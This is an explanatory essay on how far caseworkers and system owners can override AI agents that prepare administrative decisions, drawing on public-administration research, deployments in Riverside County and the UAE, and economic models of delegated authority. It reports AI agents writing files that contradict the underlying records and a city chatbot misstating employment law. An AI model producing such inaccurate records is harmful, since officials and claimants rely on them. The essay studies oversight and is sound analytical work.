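# Who can override an AI agent that runs an administrative process

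## Administrative decisions and the AI agents that now prepare or make them

An administrative process is the series of steps an organisation follows to turn an application, report or claim into a decision about a person, such as a benefit award, a building permit or a tax bill. An official receives the form, checks that it is complete, gathers evidence, applies the rules, works out the result and writes to the person, who may accept or contest the decision. Insurers and banks run similar processes, but public bodies matter more here because the people who depend on them usually cannot go elsewhere.

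Some public bodies have started to hand parts of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out several steps towards a goal, with tools such as databases, forms and e-mail. It may prepare a decision for an official to sign or issue the decision itself. Officials who introduce agents commonly promise that people will remain in charge. In daily work, the person in charge is often a caseworker, the frontline official who handles individual cases. The promise relies on an older view of caseworkers as having real power over the result.

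### Discretion at the front desk

Rules seldom settle a case completely. A housing rule may allow an office to accept a late application if the applicant had "good cause", without listing what counts. One official might accept a week in hospital but not a broken phone, while a colleague accepts both. Both officials are using discretion, which is the freedom to choose among the outcomes a rule permits. Neither has made an error, because both stayed within the rule.

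The American political scientist Michael Lipsky built his book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) around this room for choice. By "street-level bureaucrats" he meant public employees who deal with people face to face and have some latitude over what those people receive: teachers, police officers, social workers, benefit officials. Lipsky argued that their working conditions lead them, in effect, to make policy. More people need the service than the staff have time or money to serve. The law's goals are vague or in conflict, as when an official must both help claimants and guard public funds. Managers cannot sit in on every interview. Caseworkers therefore develop routines to manage their work. They ask some applicants for more proof than others, leave difficult files until later, and judge quickly by signs that have usually proved right. No legislature voted for these routines, but together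 they determine who gets what, and claimants experience the policy only through them.

This finding is awkward for anyone who wants to automate the work. Discretion lets a caseworker act when a rule fits a particular family badly. It also allows prejudice, fatigue and inconsistency to affect decisions, which is one reason agencies turned to computers. Computerization then moved part of the discretion to the people who design the systems.

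### What an agent does that older systems do not

In government, "AI" covers very different systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes, and two of the older ones help show how agents differ.

The oldest class is programs with rules written by hand, such as CalWIN, a platform that California used to determine eligibility for public benefits. Such a program does exactly what its code prescribes. When platforms of this kind failed, typically someone had coded a rule wrongly or changed a policy's meaning while translating it into code. Another class learns its rules from data, but people can still inspect them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical formula that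 weighs facts about a family, with weights derived from past child welfare records. An auditor can look up which facts raise the score.

For both, the designers decide in advance which facts go in, and a single kind of result comes out, such as a finding of eligibility or a number. People do the rest of the process.

An agent also chooses steps. Its developers give a language model a goal, plain-language instructions and a set of tools, such as permission to search a database or send an e-mail. The model then works in a loop. It proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit that the developers set. Nobody has written down the exact sequence for a given applicant beforehand, and two similar applications can take different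 routes because one record was missing.

Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that agents change what an agency has to control. An agency can check whether a risk score was correct, but with an agent it also has to judge whether the whole course of action was acceptable. This requires staff who can monitor and interrupt the agent while it runs, because an evaluation afterwards comes too late. They add that the underlying model usually comes from an outside company, so the agency controls the instructions and the tools but has little say over the training. A language model can also write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how a result came about. And it is hard to predict which administrative tasks an agent will handle reliably; as of June 2026, they knew of no evaluation that accurately measured this.

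In their review of 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 on AI in government, 31% of the papers motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. Most of what researchers know about how officials work with machines comes from studies of coded rules and risk scores. Some of it surely applies to agents, since the officials are the same sort of people under the same time pressure. But a finding about how people treat a score between 1 and 20 does not necessarily hold for how they treat a finished letter that gives reasons.

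### An invented housing-benefit office

A hypothetical office gives tenants a monthly benefit equal to their rent minus 30% of their usual monthly income. An AI agent reads each application, fetches income records from the tax authority, writes to applicants for missing papers, calculates the award and drafts the decision letter. A caseworker then opens the file, sees a short summary, the proposed award and the letter, and clicks "approve".

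A warehouse worker who pays €900 in rent applies. The latest income record shows €2,000, so the agent calculates €900 minus €600 and proposes an award of €300. But the worker normally earns €1,400, and the record is higher because the employer paid €600 of overdue wages that month. On the usual income, the award would be €900 minus €420, or €480, so the worker is about to lose €180 a month.

The rule and the arithmetic are correct, and the letter is clear and polite. The agent made its mistake earlier, when it treated one month as typical and did not look for others. If another applicant's record had a gap, the same agent might have written to ask for three payslips and found the right figure. In a hand-coded program, the designers would have had to decide how many months to count, and anyone could later read that decision in the code. In Lipsky's office, a caseworker would have decided,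 perhaps after a phone call. Here the agent made the choice at some point in its loop, and the caseworker sees a figure marked "income verified".

Where the caseworker stands in relation to the agent can vary, and three phrases have become common for it:

- A person is *in the loop* when the decision cannot take effect without that person's approval. In the housing office, no letter leaves until the caseworker clicks the button.
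- A person is *on the loop* when the agent acts by itself while the person watches and may step in. The letters go out automatically, and the caseworker follows a list of open cases and can halt one.
- A person is *over the loop* when he or she supervises the arrangement as a whole and does not follow individual cases. A head of department sets the agent's instructions and limits, looks at monthly figures or a sample of files, and can change the set-up or switch it off.

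The last phrase has the least settled meaning. A single office can combine all three, for instance by requiring approval for refusals, letting awards go out under observation and leaving the monthly figures to a manager. The reviewer is the person whose approval the office asks for, or who may step in, whatever their job title. All three phrases describe a position, but they don't specify the conditions that determine whether someone in that position would find the missing €180 and could do anything about it.

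### A dozen caseworkers in Riverside County

Deployments so far range from very cautious to very ambitious. A trial in Riverside County, California, is at the cautious end. The county's Children and Families Commission is working with Nava, a public benefit corporation, and Amplifi, a technology non-profit, on an agent that fills in benefit applications. The project began in June 2025 with $1.5 million from a Google programme.

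Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* describes the prototype as it stood in December 2025. The caseworker gives the agent a client's name and the web address of an application form. The agent searches the county's case management system and other databases for the information the form requires, enters it, and lists the fields it could not complete. The caseworker corrects the entries and submits the form. The design includes human oversight partly on principle and partly because many forms include a CAPTCHA, a test that checks whether a website's visitor is human.

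By March 2026 about a dozen staff members were using the tool, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery*. The developers had marked every field that the agent filled and added an explanation of why it chose the data, to encourage caseworkers to check before they approve. The agent now also scans the form at the start and reports what is missing, so that the client can begin looking for, for example, a medical record during the conversation. Caseworkers had found the running display of the agent's work distracting while they talked with clients, so the developers hid it behind a panel that opens on request. This is considerate to the client, but a busy caseworker will normally see the completed form without the steps the agent took to fill it in.

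Riverside gives a reviewer close to the best possible conditions. The caseworker handles one form at a time, often with the client present, and the client knows their own earnings and can point out a mistake. The agent only fills in applications for awards, which are decided later. But the evidence is thin, consisting mostly of favourable comments by staff and developers. Neither of the two Route Fifty accounts reports how often caseworkers corrected entries or how often entries needed correcting.

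### Half a government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed spoke of models that already run a series of actions "without human intervention", and said the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the change. This assessment rewards officials for deploying agents, and the announcement mentions no comparable reward for stopping one.

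In May, the UAE Cabinet approved a framework under which each ministry and federal entity forms a team, under its own minister or head, to set targets and indicators for the transition (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). The Cabinet also approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. In June, Middle East AI News reported, 50 federal entities began 90-day sprints to build their own agents.

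On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy, together with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities can develop and run agents. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* reports that government operations are to take at least 50% less time and that the quality and accuracy of government outputs are to improve by 90%, but it does not explain how the second figure would be measured. Mira, an assistant through which people will request government services in their own words, is due in March 2027. Two days after the Cabinet meeting the government presented the first 17 technology partners for FedAI, as Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap*.

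Most of this is still a plan. The government launched four agents on 20 May 2026, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, but Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as help for staff. The procurement agent supports procurement teams, and the customer service agent finds information for the employees who answer the public. The tax agent comes closest to making a decision about a particular person or firm. Its stated purpose is to improve data verification and tax review, but it is unclear whether it proposes a result that an auditor then confirms. The launch announcement gives no number of cases for any of the four agents, so it would be wrong to cite the Emirates as a country where agents already make half of the decisions in any area.

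The reviewer's future role is harder to establish. Huda Al Hashimi, an official who spoke at the launch of the project's strategic track in August, summed up the principle as "Human leads, AI enables", according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that officials will keep their judgment over "consequential matters". Neither article specifies which matters those are, and a tenant might well consider €180 a month consequential. The English-language Cabinet announcements of April, May and November contain no rule on which decisions a person must approve, though such a rule may exist elsewhere. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) refers to a practical guide for entities that design these services. The guide is available only in Arabic and is described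 as covering "human support when needed". That sounds more like help for the user than approval by an official, but the phrase is too short to be sure.

The wording also changed slightly, from autonomous decision-making in April to "models supported by Agentic AI" in November. The later phrase could describe almost any office where staff use an agent for part of their work. A ministry could meet the November target with something like the Riverside tool, or with an agent that refuses applications overnight.

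In either design, the decision will probably carry someone's name. The warehouse worker's letter might name a caseworker who clicked "approve", but other people wrote the agent's instructions, a manager set the caseworker's daily number of files, and a tribunal might review the case months later. Which of these people can change the outcome when the agent is wrong?

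## How automation moves discretion from caseworkers to system designers

In large agencies, it was doubtful decades before AI agents that the caseworker whose name is on the letter could override the process. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows two Dutch public services through computerization and argues that discretion passed from caseworkers to the people who designed the systems. The programs studied used hand-coded rules, so the findings apply only in part to AI agents.

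### Three types of agency

Bovens and Zouridis sort agencies by how much of a decision the computer makes. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, the kind Lipsky described, an official handles the case and the computer at most stores the data. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, an official handles the case through electronic forms and built-in decision trees that leave the official little choice. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, the computer handles routine cases from application to decision. Staff look after the system, and an official steps in only when someone complains or objects.

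| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive: they record data | Leading: they assess cases and form a virtual assembly line | Decisive: they carry out and control the process and communicate with the public |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
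| Legal regime | Open rules, ample discretion | Detailed rules, little discretion | Detailed rules, no discretion in carrying them out, data exchange between areas of law |

### Student grants

Before the mid-1960s, a Dutch student who wanted a state grant had to convince an official that they had talent and lacked money. The ministry regarded the grant more as a favour than a right, and officials had wide freedom over the award and its size, checked mainly by the need for a superior's signature. When parents ran a small shop without proper accounts, the official estimated their income. Women could receive less than men because officials assumed that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw an applicant arrive by car and decided that someone who owned a car could also pay for university. Officials also knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they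 were getting on.

The agency installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print officials' decisions. Automating one step forces an agency to standardize the step before it, so printing decisions from templates required fixed categories of decision. These categories let officials assess more and more cases by a standard method, and that method determined which facts the agency had to collect. The growing number of applicants also pushed the agency to standardize.

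By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but "in practice, they merely pressed a button". Today they would be described as humans in the loop. Bovens and Zouridis give no rejection rate, so it is unclear from their account how many officials studied the file before deciding.

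In 1986 a new Student Finance Act laid down the assessment in detail, and a new agency replaced the allocating officers with form processors, who typed in what students had written. The computer decided each application and printed the letter. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Students complained about the service, and staff disliked the conveyor-belt work. From about 1996 the agency reorganized again. Applicants began to enter their own data electronically, other agencies' computers supplied income and personal records, and the form processors began to disappear too.

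### Speeding fines

Until 1990, a speeding case in the Netherlands could pass through three people who each had discretion over it. The police officer who stopped the car could give a warning or write a ticket. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor looked at the circumstances and could propose a higher or lower amount or drop the case. If the driver still refused to pay, the prosecutor could bring the case before a judge.

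In 1990 the legislature moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and the state introduced a large information system. A camera now photographs the number plate. Police staff enter the data and send it to a central collection agency, whose computer calculates the fine and sends it to the driver. Drivers who exceed the limit by the same amount pay the same fine, whatever the circumstances. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine if a driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing, but the new law does not allow this. No official with any discretion looks at the case unless the driver appeals, and few drivers do.

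### What the designers decide

Someone must translate a statute into code before a program can apply it. System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts choose definitions, give vague terms a precise meaning and decide which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis regard these people as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats, since their choices determine what people receive. In their best example, the designers of the student finance system turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of those rules. The ruling means that the designers had gone beyond what the law permitted. But until then the computer presumably applied their reading to every student, whereas an official with an odd reading would have affected only the cases that official handled.

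The change had benefits. Expert systems do not make informal checks, such as looking out of the window to see whether an applicant has a car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest, in a note, that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three types for the rule of law. Keeping a caseworker in front of an AI agent also creates a screen-level bureaucracy, so the same concern may apply.

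### Child benefit and income tax

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returns to the subject with two cases that van Eck studied in 2015 and 2016. One is child benefit in the Netherlands. When a child is born, the municipality registers the birth and the data goes to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. The bank's computer prepares an application, and the parents check it. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of cases. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case was international and the data was incomplete. The computer later adjusts the amount when the child turns 6 and 12, and the parents receive these decisions only if they ask.

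Automation had gone further in income tax. The tax authority fills in most of the return with data from employers and benefit agencies, and the taxpayer corrects or confirms it. The computer decided about 90% of the 11 million returns a year, and preset fraud-risk rules selected the rest for an official to review. The decision also sets a person's official income, which other agencies use for means-tested payments, so a mistake can affect those payments too. It can also be difficult to correct. Zouridis and colleagues describe systems in which staff could not delete a withdrawn decision from the data and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate.

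By 2020 the group with discretion had grown. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of software developers worked in a separate building and proposed its own improvements to the system. Data analysts at the tax authority searched for patterns in taxpayers' records. They suggested which returns to check more closely, which taxpayers could go through a "green lane" with little checking, and which nudges might change people's behaviour. Their view of which patterns were suspicious helped determine whom inspectors examined, although they did not decide individual returns.

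Ministers and top managers kept their formal authority. They still had to decide on any new application or link between databases, even when the developers had thought of it and understood it best.

Zouridis and colleagues also report that the decision rules in both cases were virtually untraceable. The programs had grown over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. This weakens the idea that designers simply took over the caseworkers' discretion. Somebody once chose how to interpret the law, but if designers cannot find that choice in the code, they will struggle to revise it, and nobody currently holds that part of the discretion.

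### How far the argument holds

Reduced to its steps, the Dutch argument runs as follows:

- The law on a mass decision, such as a grant or a fine, can take the form of if/then rules that a program can apply.
- When the program applies them, the caseworker no longer chooses between outcomes.
- Whoever writes the program has to settle points that the law leaves open.
- Discretion has therefore moved from caseworkers to designers.

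Only some public work fits into if/then rules. Bovens and Zouridis confine their claim to "decision-making factories", the large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow. They expect discretion to move to system designers where a statute lists criteria instead of interests to weigh, where the organisation is large and centralised, and where managers who want efficiency back the lawyers and system designers. Even at the Dutch tax authority, officials with discretion still handled part of the assessments of small and medium-sized businesses in 2020.

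In both of the 2002 cases, the legislature also rewrote the law as computers took over the work. Since 1990, the law has not allowed a missing road sign to excuse a driver, so programmers at the collection agency do not decide that question. The legislature abolished that discretion, and designers gained discretion only over the points the new laws left open, such as how to calculate travel expenses.

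Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) studied two Dutch cases and, according to Zouridis and colleagues, found that officials still had room for interpretation but that the technology concealed it. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe how this happened in subsidy allocation, where the monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion had gone into them. Suppose a form asks whether an applicant lives alone, and the applicant's adult son sleeps there three nights a week. A caseworker who ticks "yes" has made a judgment, but the file shows a plain fact and a correctly calculated award. Jorna and Wagenaar also found that work instructions and management reports had replaced personal contact between frontline staff and the managers and lawyers who supervised them. A supervisor who sees only the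 report is unlikely to notice the judgment.

Zouridis and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that in legally complex work, officials can still shape the information they enter and so keep some control over the result. The objection is strong for screen-level offices, where someone has to type in the facts, but much weaker for child benefit, where most facts come straight from the municipal register.

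In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority in autumn 2018 and analysed 549 complete responses. Of these inspectors, 82 worked with INSPECT, a program that combined their observations with stored information and produced a verdict on whether a business complied with the rules. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. De Boer and Raaphorst expected that INSPECT would make inspectors feel less free, and that inspectors who felt less free would enforce the rules more rigidly.

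Users of INSPECT reported slightly less discretion than their colleagues (a standardized coefficient of −0.086, where 0 means no relation). They also had a slightly more legalistic style, applying rules more strictly and stressing sanctions more (0.097). Contrary to expectation, they paid somewhat more attention to the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors (0.109). Lower perceived discretion did not explain either difference in style.

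All these effects are small, and those on perceived discretion and on attention to others are significant only at the 10% level. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show that INSPECT caused the differences. It measured perceived discretion with a single statement, "working with the intervention policy feels like a harness", so the answers may reflect the policy as much as the software. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the program may steer inspectors directly, because they have to fit what they see into its fields. If so, caseworkers may tell a manager that they still feel free to decide even though the software influences their decisions.

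Other research is inconclusive on whether computers mainly restrict officials or help them. Goldsmith and Yang, in a largely conceptual paper, conclude that AI redistributes discretion between levels of an organisation. Their example is SALER, a program in the Spanish region of Valencia that flags irregularities in public purchasing and lets civil servants interpret or override its alerts. Busch and Henriksen (2018), in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and suggest that computerized discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. The old Dutch student office illustrates both effects. Its officials cut women's grants because women could sew, but they also rang students to ask how they were, and a computer that decides from forms does neither.

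### What happens when the instructions are in plain language

Zouridis and colleagues left AI aside in 2020, predicting only that it would in turn replace the software engineers and data analysts. Agents have since changed how precisely people must spell out a rule before a machine can apply it.

In the invented housing office, a hand-coded program would have to calculate "usual monthly income" over a fixed number of months. Suppose the designers choose the average of the last three. The warehouse worker, who earned €1,400, €1,400 and €2,000, then has a usual income of €1,600 and receives €420, which is €60 less than the correct award. But the program treats every applicant the same way, and as long as the code stays readable, a lawyer can find the rule and contest it.

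An AI agent will apply a vague phrase in a rule without needing it defined, and may interpret it differently from one applicant to the next. When rules had to be written as code, system designers decided what such phrases meant. The agent now decides this in each individual case, as caseworkers once did, without an official making the choice.

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) introduced the term *artificial discretion* for the use of AI to support or automate the discretionary part of an official's work. As de Boer and Raaphorst explain, Young and colleagues separate tasks that a few rules can decide accurately from tasks in which values compete or there is too little or too much information to identify one best answer. Hand-coded programs suit the rule-bound tasks. Agents make it possible to automate more of the open-ended ones, because a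 language model can produce an answer from a vague instruction and a messy file.

Many of an agent's choices concern the case file, while someone else decides the award. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an agent that only compiles evidence makes "discretionary micro-decisions" about what to include and how to present it. The housing caseworker will probably see the mistake if the agent's summary mentions the €600 of overdue wages, but probably won't if the payment appears only in an attachment. No housing rule specifies where to put it. The paper also reports a search of 1,304 papers on tests for agents, which found no test that met all the criteria it set for public-sector use, including realistic government tasks and measures of cost and fairness.

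Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) observed these choices in an experiment reported in *Read and Ignore*. They built four sets of files modelled on public-service work: a round of participatory budgeting, hospital ward staffing, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each set contained matters that needed attention, such as pending reviews or gaps in the records. Ten language models worked through the files in 2,400 runs under four different instructions.

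Under open instructions such as "Do what you want", agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked to summarize the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the underlying records in only half. Kozachek and Srivastava then added 600 runs with the sort of request a busy manager might make, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." This changed little for most models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked on one of the open matters in 87% of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%.

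The models in the experiment were small or, by late 2026, outdated, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the strongest current agents would do the same. The agents also had no way to ask a person a question. In about a third of the open-ended runs they stated that they needed an instruction, and an agent with a "send message" tool might have asked for one. But the experiment does show that a short instruction can leave an agent to decide whether to act, what to read first and what to write down.

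### Designers, model makers or the agent

Within an agency, *system owners* have succeeded the old system designers. They set an automated system's rules, prompts, thresholds and permissions, and can switch it off. The jump from 18.7% to 86.0% after an explicit instruction suggests that they have considerable influence over an agent's choices. System owners also choose the model. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to select one, with an admissions advice assistant in mind. It chose Mistral Small, which wrote few files and tended to respond that it needed an instruction. Apertus, another European candidate, wrote far more files, but most were boilerplate. By choosing Mistral Small, the university also chose how its assistant would tend to respond to unclear requests.

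An owner's influence depends on how exact the instructions are. An owner who writes "usual income" has, perhaps unknowingly, let the agent decide how many months to count. Specifying the months, the exceptions and the order of the checks makes the instructions close to code and gives up much of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

Where the instructions leave a gap, much depends on how the model's maker trained it. Under identical instructions, the share of open-ended runs that produced anything ranged from zero for one model to 90% for another. In their typology, Rystrøm and colleagues describe what can happen when an agency relies on outside models without enough testing of its own. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. They add that it is hard to establish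 whether a bad result from such a system comes from the training data, the model's design or the prompt. Still, discretion is a poor word for the maker's part in this, because the company's engineers shaped the model's general habits without considering what a housing office should count as usual income.

The maker of an AI system can influence decisions in every office that uses it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn that AI systems may favour their providers' interests, and that widespread use of similar systems may reduce the variety of moral outlooks among those who apply the law. In Lipsky's office, one official refused a late application and a colleague accepted it. This was unfair, but it meant that no single reading of "good cause" applied to everyone. If every office uses the same model, they may all apply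 the same overly strict reading.

According to Kozachek and Srivastava, language-model agents "exercise discretion themselves", without the professional norms, accountability or local knowledge of a caseworker. This seems right about where the choice happens, since no person picked the single month in the warehouse worker's case. That doesn't mean the agent can answer for the choice. Schmitz and Bryson point out that bureaucracies check officials' discretion through promotion, discipline and the law, which work because people care about their jobs and their freedom. These checks don't work on a language model, which has no career to lose. Schmitz and Bryson argue that when no one answers for the result of an AI system, the cause is how people designed the system and the organisation around it. An agency can keep it clear which people are responsible and give its staff the means to verify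 that the system works.

On this view the system owner is responsible for a choice that the agent makes. But that choice is hard to override if neither the owner nor the caseworker knows about it. The owner can change how the agent treats thousands of later applications, but has probably never heard of the warehouse worker. The caseworker has the worker's file open and sees "income verified". *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) hypothesizes that existing controls in public bodies only partly suit agents, because these bodies divide work between separate units and often control it through approvals that pass from one unit to another. In the housing office, the caseworker gives approval after the agent has chosen the month.

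## What an override needs in order to work

Suppose the caseworker's screen in the housing office has a "change award" button beside "approve". The caseworker then has a *formal override*, the authority, on paper or on screen, to reject or change what the system proposes. An *effective override* is the ability to change the actual outcome, in time and permanently, when one judges the system's decision wrong. If the caseworker changes the warehouse worker's monthly award from €300 to €480, the override is effective only if the worker receives €480 before the rent is due and keeps receiving it in later months.

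Overriding differs from monitoring, explanation and accountability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring an AI system, which means observing it for signs of trouble, from intervening in it. A supervisor who watches awards go out on a dashboard but cannot stop them is only monitoring. An explanation of why the agent proposed €300 may help a reviewer find the mistake, but the award stays the same until somebody changes it. Someone accountable for a decision has to answer for it, usually afterwards, to a body that can question them and demand a correction. A manager may have to answer to a tribunal for an award they never had a chance to change.

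Developers of AI agents publish far more about records than about ways to intervene. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only 6 clearly showed at what point a person or a rule could stop the agent. Two showed how to repair a wrong action, and one showed how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, and developers may have controls that they do not describe, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such controls are. Still, even a complete log of an agent's steps does not prove that anyone at the agency could have prevented them.

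### Why an uninformed superior approves

The gap between formal and effective power existed before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate studies several possible projects and recommends one. The superior can also study them, which takes time and effort, and she can always overrule him. Their interests partly differ, so the project he prefers may not be the one she prefers.

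For example, suppose there are three projects that look identical to anyone who has not studied them. One is worth 100 to the superior, one is worth nothing to her, and one would cost her 300. The subordinate never recommends the harmful project, because it would hurt him as well. There is a 60% chance that his favourite is the one worth 100. A superior who has not studied the projects can do one of three things:

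- If she picks a project blindly, she loses 67 on average, since (100 + 0 − 300) / 3 is about −67.
- If she does nothing, she gets 0.
- If she approves the recommendation, she gets 60 on average.

Approving is her best choice, even though she knows he will sometimes recommend a project that is useless to her. She has formal authority over every project, but in these cases he has the real authority.

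Now suppose she learns the facts in 20% of cases and he learns them in 90%. Out of 1,000 decisions, she makes 200 on her own knowledge. Of the other 800, he knows the facts in 720, and she approves whatever he recommends. In the last 80, neither knows the facts and nothing happens. In 360 of the 1,000 cases, he recommends a project that is useless to her. She overrules him in 72 of those and approves the other 288.

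In general, her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB minus the cost of her effort, where E is her chance of learning the facts, e is his, α is the chance that his favourite is also hers, and B is what her favourite is worth. The numbers above give 20 + 43.2 = 63.2. Learning the facts about one more decision is worth (1 − αe)B to her, or 46. If his favourite matched hers 90% of the time instead of 60%, it would be worth 19. A superior therefore has less reason to check a subordinate who is usually right.

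Aghion and Tirole show that a supervisor also loses real authority when she has too many subordinates or when a decision is urgent. But in their model, a subordinate who expects few interventions works harder to find good projects. An AI agent doesn't need this encouragement, so an agency that overloads its reviewers loses control and gains only lower costs.

They also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision later, at a cost. If reversing costs 50, a superior who discovers a loss of 30 will let the decision stand. Similarly, an official who can reopen an award only after it has gone out may leave mistakes uncorrected when they seem small to the agency, even though they can matter a lot to a tenant.

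The model fits AI agents imperfectly because its subordinate has interests of his own, such as a career or an easier workload. For AI agents, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) replaces divergent interests with the possibility that a system has tendencies its principal did not intend, or that its behaviour drifts over time. The main result should still hold, since it requires only that the agent knows more about the case than the reviewer and is right often enough to be worth following.

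Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed superior still has some power if some recommendations could harm her and the subordinate has evidence she can verify. She can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful recommendations. A caseworker could likewise refuse to sign any award without seeing three months of payslips. This would have exposed the warehouse worker's overdue wages, but it works only if the caseworker knows which evidence to demand and has time to read it.

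### Effort beside a capable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an organisation with one employee and one AI. The organisation gives one of them the final decision. The AI finds the best option for the organisation in a certain share of cases, without further cost, whereas the employee has to make an effort to find anything.

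If the AI has the final decision, the employee's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing. The better the AI is, the less often that happens, and the less reason the employee has to study the case. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as falling "asleep at the wheel". An employee who has the final decision works harder but still relies partly on the AI as a fallback.

Their simplest version gives exact figures. If E is the share of cases in which the AI finds the answer, the employee finds it in a share of 1 − E when the AI decides and 1 − βE when the employee decides. The number β measures how much the employee likes the AI's choice, compared with their own favourite. With β = 0.5, improving the AI has this effect on the employee:

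| Share of cases in which the employee finds the answer | AI finds it in 60% of cases | AI finds it in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the final decision | 40% | 10% |
| Employee has the final decision | 70% | 55% |

A moderately good AI can leave the organisation worse off than no AI. Suppose the organisation gains 100 from its preferred option and 80 from the employee's. Without an AI, the employee studies every case and the organisation gets 80. If the organisation gives the final decision to an AI that finds the answer in 30% of cases, the employee's effort falls to 70% and the organisation gets 30 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 80, or about 69. The organisation does better with the AI only if the AI finds the answer in more than 75% of cases. A strong current agent may well do that on routine applications. But when the AI finds the answer in 90% of cases and has the final decision, the employee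 makes up for only one in ten of its failures.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do best to let people decide even where the AI decides better. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) quotes Athey as saying that an organisation might "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention". The model also yields stranger advice, such as using a less reliable AI than the organisation could afford, or one whose choices annoy employees enough that they prefer to decide for themselves. A benefits office would find it hard to defend either policy to claimants who received wrong decisions as a result.

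The basic model leaves out the most troublesome kind of failure, in which the AI gives a wrong answer instead of none. Its AI either finds the right option or recommends nothing, so the employee knows when help is needed. The housing agent, however, marked the income as verified on the basis of a wrong figure. Athey and colleagues extend the model to an AI that sometimes recommends a worse option, but they describe only how much effort a rational employee would make and include no data on what employees do.

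### What the reviewer needs and what the system needs

Knowledge of the case is only part of what a reviewer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can change the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks this power, and so does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.
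- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a task so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, and no other goal, such as a production target, pushes that aim aside.

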